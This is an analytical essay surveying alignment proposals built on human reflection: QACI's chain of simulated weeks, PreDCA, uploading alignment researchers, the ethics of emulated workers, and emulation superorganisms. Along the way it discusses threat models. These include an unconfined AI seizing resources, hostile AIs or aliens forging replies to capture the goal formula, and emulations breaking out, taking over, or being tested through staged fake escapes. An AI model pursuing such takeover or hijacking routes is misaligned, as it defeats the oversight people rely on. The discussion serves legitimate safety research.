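Nobody can compute S, so the AI has to estimate it, as it does with Christiano's 2012 definition. Leake imagines an AI that returns a single action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then halts. The command would almost certainly build and start a better AI. Ines therefore marks commands rather than worlds. If she distrusts maximizing a score, she can give the highest mark to a command that builds an assistant that keeps asking people what they want.

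### Three weeks that start on the same Monday

A week is too short to work out what the future should be like, but Ines can reply with an expression that reruns the week with a new text in the file. Q(x) is the value of her reply when the file contains x.

In the first week, the file contains q₀. Ines decides that a lot depends on how much of the future should go to animals. She spends four days reading about pain in insects, and on Friday she visits a pig farm, which affects her more than anything she has read. She writes a note, n₁, with her sources, a program that estimates how many insects a planet could support, a warning about a badly run experiment, and a sentence saying that the farm upset her. Then she saves the expression Q(n₁).

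The second week starts on the same Monday, and this Ines has never read about insect pain or visited the farm. She spends two days on the note and finds a mistake in the program. She sees no need to repeat the farm visit, so she moves on to what should happen when people disagree. Her note, n₂, contains the corrected estimate, a draft voting rule and a remark that the earlier work on animals may have been emotional. She saves Q(n₂).

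The third Ines reads n₂ and writes a scoring function, u. The formula can now work backwards:

Q(q₀) = Q(n₁) = Q(n₂) = u.

The third Ines still has the facts, the corrected program and the voting rule. She also knows that the first Ines visited a farm and that another copy distrusted her reaction. She can't tell whether the visit taught the first Ines something important or just put her in a bad mood. She also lacks whatever skill the first Ines gained from four days of reading scientific papers. She could visit the farm herself, but if every copy has to repeat her predecessors' experiences, the chain makes little progress.

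Reading time limits Ines more than the size of the file does. A gigabyte holds about a billion characters of plain text. At 250 words, or roughly 1,500 characters, a minute, she could read 4.5 million characters in a 50-hour week, which is less than half a per cent of the file and would leave her no time to think. Programs help because she can run them without reading every line. In her replies, she can also ask the formula to carry out enormous computations and put the results in the next file. But if she uses these computations to examine the AI outside, she faces the same danger of being influenced as Christiano's boxed person.

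Even rare accidents are likely to break a long chain. Suppose that each week there is a one in 100,000 chance that something stops Ines from replying, such as being hit by a truck. A chain of a million weeks would then have only about a five in 100,000 chance of finishing without an accident. Leake proposes branching the chain, so that several copies work on each step and the next copy can ignore a missing or garbled reply. If two copies receive slightly different wordings and their accidents are independent, both fail about once in ten billion steps, and the risk to the whole chain falls to about one in 10,000.

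One reader pointed out that the process could also be paradoxical, because Ines might always reply with "one minus whatever this process returns", which has no consistent value. The language she writes her replies in therefore can't contain a complete definition of the process that interprets them. The reader suggested a hierarchy of processes, each able to refer only to those below it. A fixed limit on the length of the chain would also remove the paradox, but the designers would have to decide in advance how long she may reflect.

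### Fresh copies and a single long memory

HCH and QACI both use short-lived copies, but HCH divides a question among them, while QACI mostly passes a growing body of work from one copy to the next. QACI therefore resembles one person reflecting for many years, with a file in place of her memory. As in HCH, no copy lives long enough to grow bitter or slowly lose her mind. Each copy judges the notes with the values Ines had on the first Monday, so only the notes can carry a change in values from one week to the next.

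The more she defers to the notes, the less protection this gives. Suppose each week's work adds a random error of typical size 1 to her view on some question. A single mind that carries every error forward will typically be about 10 units from its starting point after 100 weeks, since random errors add up with the square root of their number. Now suppose each fresh copy gives the notes 90 per cent of the weight and her original view 10 per cent. Her typical distance from the starting point then levels off at 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, as the chain grows.

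The same pull also limits real learning. If the evidence moves her view by 1 unit a week in the right direction, the chain stalls 10 units from where she began, even if the truth is 50 units away. If Ines trusts the notes completely, this limit disappears, but so does the protection. This trade-off applies to a moral conclusion that took forty weeks to reach, but not to a mathematical proof, which she can check for herself.

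Because every copy starts from the same state, every copy also has the same weaknesses. A person who keeps her memories may grow tired of a seductive argument or remember being misled by a similar one. A fresh Ines encounters it for the first time each week, and if she is persuaded, she may spend the week making it more persuasive for the next copy. A character in Leake's dialogue raises this possibility alongside the truck, but the answer he gets works well only for the truck, because copies of one person tend to fall for the same text, as in HCH. Leake has said elsewhere that a takeover of this kind seems unlikely, but he doesn't have an answer to it.

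### Finding the wrong block

The formula may find the file in the wrong place. Leake distinguishes naive mistakes, where it lands on matter that matches by chance, from adversarial ones, where another mind has arranged the match. Naive mistakes should mostly cancel out. Suppose the correct location has weight 0.6, and Ines would give command A a mark of 0.9 and command B 0.2. Marks from random locations are the same for both commands on average, so A still wins. Marks from adversarial locations might all be 0 for A and 1 for B. If those locations have combined weight w, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.12 + w, so B wins once w exceeds 0.42.

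Even less weight is enough when Ines is nearly indifferent. Suppose she would give thousands of commands marks between 0.89 and 0.90. Her preferences then change their scores by at most 0.006, so hostile locations with a combined weight of only 0.02 can decide which command wins. This could do harm if one of those commands has a flaw she didn't notice. One reader suggested choosing a single hypothesis at random instead of averaging. If 5 per cent of the weight were hostile, the AI would then have a 5 per cent chance of being completely controlled by the hostile locations and a 95 per cent chance of being unaffected by them.

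*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes another way to fail. Programs that find the file correctly in the real universe may return garbage in the altered ones, where the formula needs them. The random data may also be on the disk, on the screen and in a backup. If g changes only the disk, Ines may still see noise on her screen. A critic asked whether this kind of "what if" has a definite meaning. Leake replied that the mathematics would always define some replacement, though possibly not the intended one. I think Leake thereby concedes most of the critic's worry, since the AI will pursue whatever the mathematics defines.

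To make errors less likely, Leake and Persson let the searches for the question and the reply share information, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the physics. They also have the formula find the question once and reuse its location throughout the chain, so the risk of a wrong location doesn't build up week by week. It still has to find each reply separately.

### Other minds that want to answer

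An AI built years after Ines's week could fill its surroundings with signed replies that suit its own aims. The formula therefore favors the closest match in time, which should be Ines's own. This doesn't help if someone starts a hostile AI during the week, because the AI could answer before she does. The danger also grows with the length of the chain, since every replay gives the people around her another week to start such an AI. Leake lists this as an open problem.

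The attackers could also live in another universe. An alien civilization might generate the same gigabyte, or imitate Ines's surroundings well enough to capture the search, which is an example of the wider problem of hostile hypotheses in the universal prior. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, any given string of data may appear in some branch of history. Leake doesn't know whether this would let aliens forge every block the designers could make, and asks for help from someone who knows more physics. The fallback is to hope that Ines works out a decision theory that makes such attacks pointless, but that can protect people only if she is the one answering.

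### A readable question gives the game away

The real file contains noise, so if Ines opens it and finds a sensible question, she knows at once that she is hypothetical and that the world around her matters to the AI only because of what she will write. She might panic or stop caring. Leake answers that some people understand the situation well enough to act properly in it, and claims to be one of them. In the dialogue, the characters discover that they are fictional, and one argues that it is sensible to keep influencing the more real world outside theirs.

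It is hard to know how far to trust this assurance, because nobody has been in that position. The designers could rehearse by secretly putting a readable question in the file and watching what Ines does. If she saw a question after that, she might suspect another rehearsal, which could keep her calm but might also make her careless. The weekly restart rules out the slow shift of loyalty towards simulated people that could happen under Christiano's definition, but if the discovery itself changes what she cares about, that change will happen again every week.

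The copies may also matter morally. If the AI simulates them in detail, each is a person whose life stops after a week. As the volunteer, Leake would accept this, and notes that an AI could save the copies or recreate them later.

### A goal with no AI to pursue it

Orthogonal's plan requires a formal goal, for which QACI is the main candidate, and an AI that takes a formal goal as input and acts on it. No such AI exists. Developers shape today's language models with examples and feedback, and can't rely on a model to pursue only the formula it is given. Leake regards language models as a distraction from the kind of AI that matters, and thinks publishing a method for building that kind would be extremely dangerous, so outsiders have little to assess.

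The AI would also need strict confinement. Leake writes that if it could affect the world through anything except its final output, it would seize the world's resources to improve its estimate of S. A commenter objected that a machine this constrained would probably have to be far more intelligent than people to be useful, whereas a good plan would start working gradually. Readers also raised two worries familiar from Christiano's definition: that the AI might do great damage before it knew what the person wanted, and that it might never act at all. Leake replied to the first that the AI can guess early on that Ines dislikes destruction.

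### Inferring her goal instead of asking

Leake took the idea of fixing on the user's past from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a protocol by Vanessa Kosoy that never asks the user anything. The AI looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing, and works out which of them is its user. It then infers her utility function, a numerical measure of what she is trying to achieve, and pursues her goals more effectively than she can. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes attributing a goal to someone when the goal is short to describe but any program that achieves it as well as she does is long. "Win at chess" might pass this test for a grandmaster. "Do exactly what she does" fails, because describing that goal takes as long as describing her. PreDCA doesn't need a copy of Ines to reflect, so it avoids the risk of a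 copy drifting. But if reflection would have given her new values, the AI will miss them unless they are already implicit in how she behaves. Critics object that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that asking which AI we should build already treats us as agents with values, and that the theory could be extended to people with divided or changing preferences if necessary.

Neither scheme is close to use in 2026. The 2023 formalization still appears to be the fullest published account of QACI. Leake later described a possible successor, "QACI 2", which would not need the random file and would identify the user as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer. Kosoy has renamed PreDCA twice, first to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as informal. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory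 (CORAL), is still working on the mathematics of agents that such a protocol would need. Her paper *Ambiguous Online Learning*, on the 2026 programme of the Conference on Learning Theory, is part of that work. ALTER (2026), an Israeli organisation that supports her work, reports that she and her team are funded until about the end of 2027.

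## Emulations of trusted researchers

An AI with one of the formal goals that Christiano and Leake describe could estimate what a person would say without anyone running an emulation of her. In other proposals, a laboratory would choose researchers it trusts, copy them into software by whole brain emulation, and put the copies to work. This avoids the difficulty of using a formula to pick out a person. But each copy would be a real and perhaps very powerful person whose values might change.

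These researchers would also have a different job, studying how to make AI safe, and their conclusions need not define any AI's goal. They become reflectors when other people start deferring to them, or when they build a more capable successor and must choose its goals.

### davidad's plan

David Dalrymple (davidad) gave a short talk on what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he discusses the plan with host jacobjacob, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom.

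The plan would upload alignment researchers. The host explains that most strategies try to slow AI down or make these researchers more productive, while this one "simply" runs them faster. At the time, OpenAI hoped to build an automated alignment scientist for the same purpose, but the host thinks people might have better grounds to trust an upload that began as a human. The dialogue doesn't cover how much faster the researchers would run, or what they would produce beyond progress on alignment.

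Most of the discussion concerns what a scanner must record. The standard argument is that it can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse further than across a synapse, the tiny gap where one neuron signals to another. Any other fast signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. davidad warns that a scanner can't ignore the proteins in those membranes, which determine how a neuron responds. He was about 70 per cent confident that measuring them would be a serious obstacle, and about 30 per cent confident that the glia, the brain's other main class of cells, would be one.

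His preferred method swells the tissue in a gel until its fine structure is visible under ordinary light microscopes. He calculates that the human central nervous system, with a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, would fill 1.9 cubic metres after swelling elevenfold in each direction. One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years (about 3 × 10⁸ seconds) would take some 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. The host puts the whole project at 15 years and roughly $500 billion. X-rays from particle accelerators could bring the cost of the imaging equipment down to about $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of labelled protein, so this works only if a cell's proteins can be inferred from its shape.

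The scan also destroys the brain. One commenter expected volunteers to be atypical and possibly "a dangerous fanatic". Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers, and people who are about to die anyway. But volunteers would also have to be good at alignment research, which leaves few candidates, and the project would be selecting its trusted people partly for their willingness to be killed by the scan.

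### Researchers who can't form memories

In the comments, davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The software would reproduce the brain's connections as they were when scanned, but not the rules by which they change.

It is unclear how useful such a researcher would be. The host suggested uploading an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist on the way into the exam, and guessed that the copy would still do well. Another participant replied that most of the medallist's learning happened in the months before. A copy of the physicist Edward Witten who couldn't build new knowledge on new knowledge would know a great deal of string theory but write no groundbreaking papers. According to davidad, Yudkowsky thought this limitation made uploads useless for reducing the danger from AI. davidad was undecided, because short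 stretches of thought might be enough if factored cognition works. His plan therefore depends, as HCH does, on the unanswered question of whether factored cognition works.

He added that he didn't think even uploads with working memories would save the world, which is partly why he no longer pursues the idea. One commenter guessed that a community of unenhanced researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone at the end. Another thought a hundred years would be enough if the problem can be solved at all. Running researchers faster gives them more time but no new way to recognize a bad idea they all find convincing.

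### How far brain emulation has come

At the end of 2026, brain emulation is still at the stage of worms and flies. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. When the report was written, nobody had recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. According to the report, faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

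The most visible progress has been with the fruit fly. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons that makes a virtual body walk and groom itself. The simulation can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). That autumn, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so programmers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. Hobbyists soon used the map to run a simulation that appeared to play video games.

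In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of a connection or the electrical properties of each cell. In several demonstrations, software trained on top of the map produces most of the behavior. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained so heavily on one song that it can't play others.

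In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such behaviour can be. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walks very much like a fly, although no animal has that combination of brain and body. Similarly, a copy of Ines might talk just like her because engineers had trained some component to fill the gaps in her scan. Her friends could be satisfied with the copy even if it would reflect quite differently from Ines.

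Scientists have had the worm's full wiring diagram for nearly forty years but still haven't managed to emulate it. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng takes this failure as evidence that wiring alone doesn't contain enough information. The institute reports that a map of the mouse brain is probably another 10 to 15 years away.

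Max Schons, who wrote *Building Brains on a Computer*, guesses that human brain emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. The guess assumes success with small brains first, and he says it could easily be 20 to 50 years out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo that quotes this forecast, predicts human-level AI well before then. Even a superintelligent AI would probably need about a year to produce an emulation, because laboratory neurons take months to mature and somebody has to test the method on mice.

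The memo also estimates how fast an emulated person could run. One person would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of her synapses in memory. The chips simulate a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and all of them must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds, of which calculation needs about 11. At ten times human speed, each step can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour and does at most five hours' work in that time. Each hour of work therefore costs at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. Most of these figures are rough calculations made with an AI's help, but the emulation would still cost more than the professional even if they contained large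 errors.

Memory is the part of emulation most directly relevant to value drift. According to the memo, researchers understand fairly well the rules by which neurons respond from moment to moment, but not the rules by which connections change over hours and days. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect how connections change. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore stay coherent and recognizably the same person while its temperament slowly changed, as if it were on a long course of drugs. This is an inference from the effects of drugs and genes, since nobody has an emulation to test. If it is right, every copy running on the same software would probably change in similar ways, so comparing the copies would not expose the fault. An upload who can't form memories would avoid this kind of drift, but she also couldn't learn anything.

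### The case against trying

Some critics think emulation research is harmful in itself. Long before researchers can copy a trustworthy person, they will have accurate models of how parts of the brain learn, and companies building AI will be able to use them. These models would be hard to keep secret in a project that needs so many people and so much equipment. On this view, the research does harm until it succeeds completely, and most projects stop short of that.

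The critics also object to filling gaps in the data with machine learning. Finding a component that makes the system competent is easier than finding the one a human brain uses, so engineers could end up with something that behaves like a person for half a minute and then gradually becomes something else.

Neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, and the critics attribute this to how little neuroscientists understand yet. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive only about a day sooner. But that figure is the average effect of a small field, and the critics are worried about a project that nearly achieves emulation. Their argument is also weaker if human-level AI arrives first by other means, as the memo predicts.

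### Wyeth's definitions

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) proposes making an emulation without a brain scanner. He begins with what he calls an existence proof. He believes that if someone scanned his brain and ran the copy faster, the copy would still care about his family, saving the world, and him. He half-seriously practises not turning against weaker versions of himself by not squashing insects. He suspects that emulation is essentially the only way for a more intelligent agent to be aligned with a less intelligent one, and he divides the idea into four claims.

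*Weak upload sufficiency* is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, so that if it took over the world, it would protect her rather than take her apart for raw materials. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts to carry out what the original wanted before the upload.

The other two claims concern alternatives to emulation. *Weak upload necessity* holds that it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless the agent contains an emulation of her, explicitly or implicitly. On this view, if an AI became aligned with her by watching her and learning her preferences, it would be because its model of her had become an emulation. *Strong upload necessity* holds that a perfectly aligned successor must be an emulation.

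Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency and thinks strong sufficiency is approximately true of some people. He finds strong necessity plausible and believes it more firmly than strong sufficiency, since no law of nature guarantees that people will cooperate with their own copies. He allows for exceptions to strong necessity, such as a truly selfless altruist whom other altruists might serve equally well. He believes in aligning one AI with one person, not with "human values".

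### Learning a person from her behaviour

Wyeth would create an emulation through imitation learning, by training a model to predict what a person does in various circumstances. He hopes the best way to predict her would turn out to be simulating her brain. A model that did so should continue to behave like her in new situations.

Yudkowsky objects that the model's task is harder than being Ines. Simulating her once produces one thing she might do, but training scores the model on the probability it gave to what she actually did, and working out that probability may take a great many simulated runs. The model may therefore become something cleverer than she is, like an alien actress playing a human part, and nobody would know how it behaves when it isn't imitating her.

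Wyeth accepts the argument and tries to make prediction easier. If the model also receives detailed readings from Ines's brain and body, her next action is nearly determined, and predicting someone whose actions are fully determined is no harder than simulating her. A model with fresh readings could succeed just by detecting what she has already decided, so he would supply older and older readings as training goes on. He would also start from an untrained network rather than a large language model, so that if training failed, the resulting model would probably not be much smarter than Ines. He says the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the model never has to predict the world around her, which requires a very carefully built environment. He expects emulations to lag behind ordinary AI in capability, so the plan works best if governments pause more dangerous kinds of AI.

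Wyeth admits that, without countermeasures, even a perfect emulation of Ines would drift away from her if it were made only once. It would have to keep studying her to keep understanding her goals. He suspects that strong sufficiency, in which the emulation acts as her agent, usually decays eventually into weak sufficiency, in which it is merely fond of her, and sometimes into something worse.

But Ines changes too. Wyeth defines strong sufficiency by what she wanted before the upload, while an emulation that keeps studying her will learn what she wants now. After ten years the two may differ, and he doesn't say which the emulation should serve.

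### Does approving of a change show that it was good?

A commenter under Wyeth's post doubted that a copy would stay aligned for long. The commenter's own values had changed in ten years, so a copy running much faster would quickly diverge. At five times human speed, a copy would go through ten years of change in two years, and at a hundred times, in about five weeks. Running faster would also change the copy's experience, since conversations with ordinary people would become tedious.

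Wyeth answered that "we usually endorse the way that our values change over time", so divergence isn't necessarily bad. He also felt affection for the person he was 10 or 15 years ago and couldn't imagine letting anyone kill that person.

The commenter replied that the self who endorses the change is the one who already has the new values. The commenter guessed that such approval is 70 per cent tautology, 20 per cent a habit of justifying our decisions afterwards, and only 10 per cent what the earlier self would have said if asked. The commenter might be horrified by a future self whose values had drifted for hundreds of years. Wyeth replied, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." The commenter suggested that Wyeth at four or five would have wanted more spent on sweets and toys. Wyeth said that he had wanted to play with swords and still did, and that minds become much more stable in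 adulthood. The commenter agreed in part, but thought that adults' preferences still change over decades and that people predict those changes badly.

The commenter is right about the logic. Suppose that half of all changes in people's values are for the better, and that people later approve of 95 per cent of the good changes and 90 per cent of the bad ones. If Ines approves of a change, the chance it was good rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. If she regrets it, the chance it was bad rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Approval is weak evidence, and regret is stronger, because people approve of nearly all changes, good or bad.

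Emulation allows a better test. If the original is still alive, or the laboratory still has the scan, somebody can describe the change to a version of Ines who hasn't undergone it. Her agreement would mean more than the changed copy's, provided nobody had manipulated her. Her refusal would be less conclusive, because before visiting a pig farm she might reject views she would rightly hold afterwards. If her earlier self always had the last word, she could never learn anything she couldn't accept in advance.

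Knowing what caused the change also helps. If engineers find that a faulty learning rule made the copy more trusting, her satisfaction at being more trusting doesn't count in favour of the change. If she changed her mind because she found an error in an argument, others can check the error. Many changes have neither sort of cause. People's values shift when they move to another country or fall in love, and neither the earlier nor the later self is an impartial judge of the shift.

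How much this matters depends on what the emulation is for. Wyeth mainly wants to prevent AI from killing everyone, and a copy who had changed a lot would probably still want that. But if the copy's conclusions will decide the future, it isn't enough for her to be fond of her original.

### Speed, isolation and power

Nobody has emulated a person, so any claim about how emulation would affect a researcher's mind is conjecture. Wyeth grants that running a copy 10,000 times faster than everything else could drive it insane, though he thinks competent schemes would avoid this. At that speed, a day's wait for an answer from outside would last 27 years for the copy. At five times human speed, a one-hour meeting with ordinary people would take her five hours, which is tiresome but bearable. Other emulations running at the same speed could keep her company. They would then form a small society with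 its own habits and opinions. A year would pass there for every ten weeks outside, and the group might grow apart from the people it works for even if none of its members became lonely or ill.

Power may be a greater danger. The essay *3. Uploading* argues that having human desires, as Stalin did, is very different from wanting what is good for other humans. An upload could copy herself, think faster and perhaps improve her own mind, and the essay warns that even a very moral person in that position might become a meddling autocrat. It draws on the record of dictators, but concedes that they may be a biased sample. The record probably overstates the risk for any one researcher, because dictators seized power and the researchers would be chosen partly for not wanting it. But it may understate the risk from copying, since no dictator has been able to fill a government with copies of himself.

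To guard against bad individuals, Wyeth wants to emulate more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and perhaps everyone eventually, so that the decent ones can band together and enforce norms as people do now. This protects people only while no emulation is far more capable than the others. *3. Uploading* warns that if uploads can enhance themselves, whoever does so fastest may overpower the rest, and it concludes that only an aligned AI could police them. In that case uploading depends on a solution to alignment, so it can't replace one.

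A commenter under Wyeth's post worried that emulations could be abused, since owners of private servers could do whatever they liked to them without anyone finding out. The commenter thought that governments respect people's rights partly because people can rise up, which emulations on a private server can't do.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai asked Wyeth why he thought emulation was the only way, and suspected that the answer lay in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. A person's wishes are vague and partly contradictory, but there may be facts about the correct way to turn them into definite preferences. If there are, an AI could find and apply them without emulating anybody. If not, emulating the person may be the only way to learn what she would come to want.

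Wyeth took the second view. He thinks a person's values are about as complicated as her mind, so working them out exactly means running the mind. He also doubts that even one person's values always settle into a single result, and guesses that whether they do depends on the person's surroundings. This matters more for a reflector than for a researcher, because the laboratory that creates the emulation's surroundings would then help determine her conclusions.

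Wei Dai pointed out that, on the first view, an emulated person might be a worse successor than some other kind of AI, because she might lack the ability or the inclination to discover how her own wishes ought to become preferences. Philosophers disagree widely about metaethics and seem unlikely to agree soon, so he thought it unwise to rest a plan on either view. Wyeth replied that his plan doesn't depend on which view is right, because if a correct method exists, some uploads can discover it, or build an AI that does, once the immediate danger has passed. He would choose the first few batches of uploads for philosophical competence to avoid locking in a mistake.

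Choosing which researchers to upload first creates other problems. Wei Dai noted that philosophical competence correlates with atheism, so the first uploads would not represent humanity and many people would oppose them. He also asked why they would upload everyone else once they held power. Wyeth said he couldn't guarantee even his own place among them, but that if he were included, he would try to upload many "rationalists", members of the LessWrong community, and would not take sole control. He stated these good intentions without yet having had that power, and choosing rationalists for the second batch would make the first group's lack of representativeness worse.

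They also disagreed about how much could go wrong. Wei Dai feared that some uploads would do terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies, or would waste most of what the future could offer. Wyeth took the first danger seriously but thought good government might prevent it. The possible waste troubled him less, because he doesn't believe in "correct" values and can satisfy most of his preferences without vast resources. Wei Dai preferred a pause of several decades, until people understand how philosophical problems get solved. He found uploading carefully selected people somewhat acceptable, but a lot scarier than a pause, partly because power corrupts.

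### What emulated workers are owed

Emulating people also raises the question of how to treat them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company deceives her into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her mind until she behaves. It often returns her to earlier, more productive states, and she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

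Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this treatment: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own, so they don't need to prove that Emma is conscious. The company can't easily plead self-defence, because it created the danger it is guarding against. Bradley and Saad leave open the possibility of ethical alignment, but they would delay building such systems until somebody has worked out how to align them ethically.

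Emma also sends parts of her problems to copies that exist only long enough to answer. HCH has the same structure. Defining it harms nobody, but if a laboratory used emulations to run the ten-level tree that Christiano discussed, it would create more than a billion people who each live for a day.

Unlike Emma, a trusted researcher can agree beforehand, and her copy will remember agreeing. But when she agreed, she may have expected to be the one who left the laboratory, not the copy who has to do the work. Her consent would mean more if each copy could refuse or stop, though a laboratory that lets a powerful emulation leave gives up much of its control. Treating the copies decently may also be safer. Wyeth expects that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to break out and take over her original's life.

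*3. Uploading* suggests that an original and all her copies share one vote and one unit of moral worth. Sharing a vote would stop anyone from winning elections by copying herself, but the claim about moral worth is harder to accept because it implies that a thousand copies in pain matter no more than one.

Some of the measures used on Emma would also defeat the purpose of emulating a reflector. As an extra precaution, OpenMind gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. This makes her a more predictable worker, but it would prevent anyone from learning from her what she would want after reflection. Deception causes a similar conflict. A laboratory can't be sure how she would behave with real power unless it tests her while she believes she has it. Once she knows about such tests, she has reason to doubt everything the laboratory tells her, including the facts on which she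 is supposed to base her conclusions.

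## Copies reset to a saved state: Shulman's groups of emulations

The most direct remedy for value drift in an emulated researcher is to delete her before she changes and start a fresh copy from the same saved state. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) explains why groups of emulations might adopt this practice. Shulman was forecasting how emulations would behave in a competitive economy, and he did not suggest using them to work out anyone's values. A reflector needs to be as steady as the workers he described, but she also has to learn.

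Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, as ants do for a colony.

### Keeping every copy's motives the same

Copies of Ines start with identical motives because they start as the same mind, but their experiences then differ. One might spend a month inspecting weapons laboratories while another spends it negotiating with the people who run them. By the end, the first may be much more suspicious than the second.

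Shulman's groups would begin by studying the saved state. They could give copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly. Whatever they learned about one copy's loyalties would apply to every other copy when it started. The results go out of date as a copy gains experience, so members of the group would agree beforehand to be deleted after a limited time. A fresh copy in the tested state would then take over the work.

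Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them agree to such resets. One is the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, not personal identity. On a view like this, replacing a copy with one made the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman points out that the question concerned a person's successor, whereas a deleted copy may leave behind only sibling copies. Other volunteers might accept deletion for a cause, like a soldier willing to die for her country a hundred million times as long as other copies can carry on her life.

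### Why competition favours such groups

A group that can delete its members freely gets more work out of the same computers. People's productivity varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so the group saves its worker's state regularly and uses copies from her most productive moment for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the worker first studies the material, and the group then saves her state again and divides the job among many copies of it. The group can also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the most successful as a template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

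Because emulated workers are easy to copy, their wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running them. Even a modest advantage would then let a superorganism outbid emulations who insist on staying alive. Governments could forbid superorganisms, but Shulman expects the economy to double in perhaps weeks, so a country that allowed them might soon dominate the others. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Suppose that a surprise attack destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacking side. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could soon replace the members it lost.

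A government could also staff its army and police with copies of one saved state, even enough to have one officer for each of its other residents. Shulman saw that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. He also imagined rival superorganisms enforcing treaties through joint inspection teams. Each team would include copies from every side, send only short public messages, and return regularly to its saved state, so that nobody would need to fear an inspector carrying military secrets home. Resets suit inspectors, who should forget nearly everything they see, better than reflectors, whose work is wasted if they forget it.

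This competition does not favour groups with good values. Shulman warns that some alterations to the software may make workers more productive at the risk of driving them mad or changing what they want, and groups that refuse such alterations may lose to groups that accept them. Resets would then preserve any changed values. He therefore recommends selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, in the hope that benevolent ones will form the first superorganisms.

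### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He suspected Shulman of picturing a mind's values as a small, fixed file. If so, installing the same file throughout a vast organization would take almost no effort. But Hanson doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a large mind. As the parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort.

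A reset avoids part of this difficulty because it replaces the whole mind, so nobody has to find out where the values are. But it also erases everything the copy has learned since the state was saved. If Ines's values were a separate file, a laboratory could restore that file each night and let her keep her knowledge. But her concern for pigs may consist partly of remembering what a pig farm was like, in which case the laboratory can't remove one without damaging the other.

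Hanson also thought that a group relying on brief copies of a single version would innovate much less. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be unable to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. He expected efforts to make people even more loyal to weaken other abilities, such as mental agility, because evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams. In nature and in human organizations, close agreement about values is common within a brain or a small team and much rarer across a nation. People who want different things still cooperate through property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree, before its creation, that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running.

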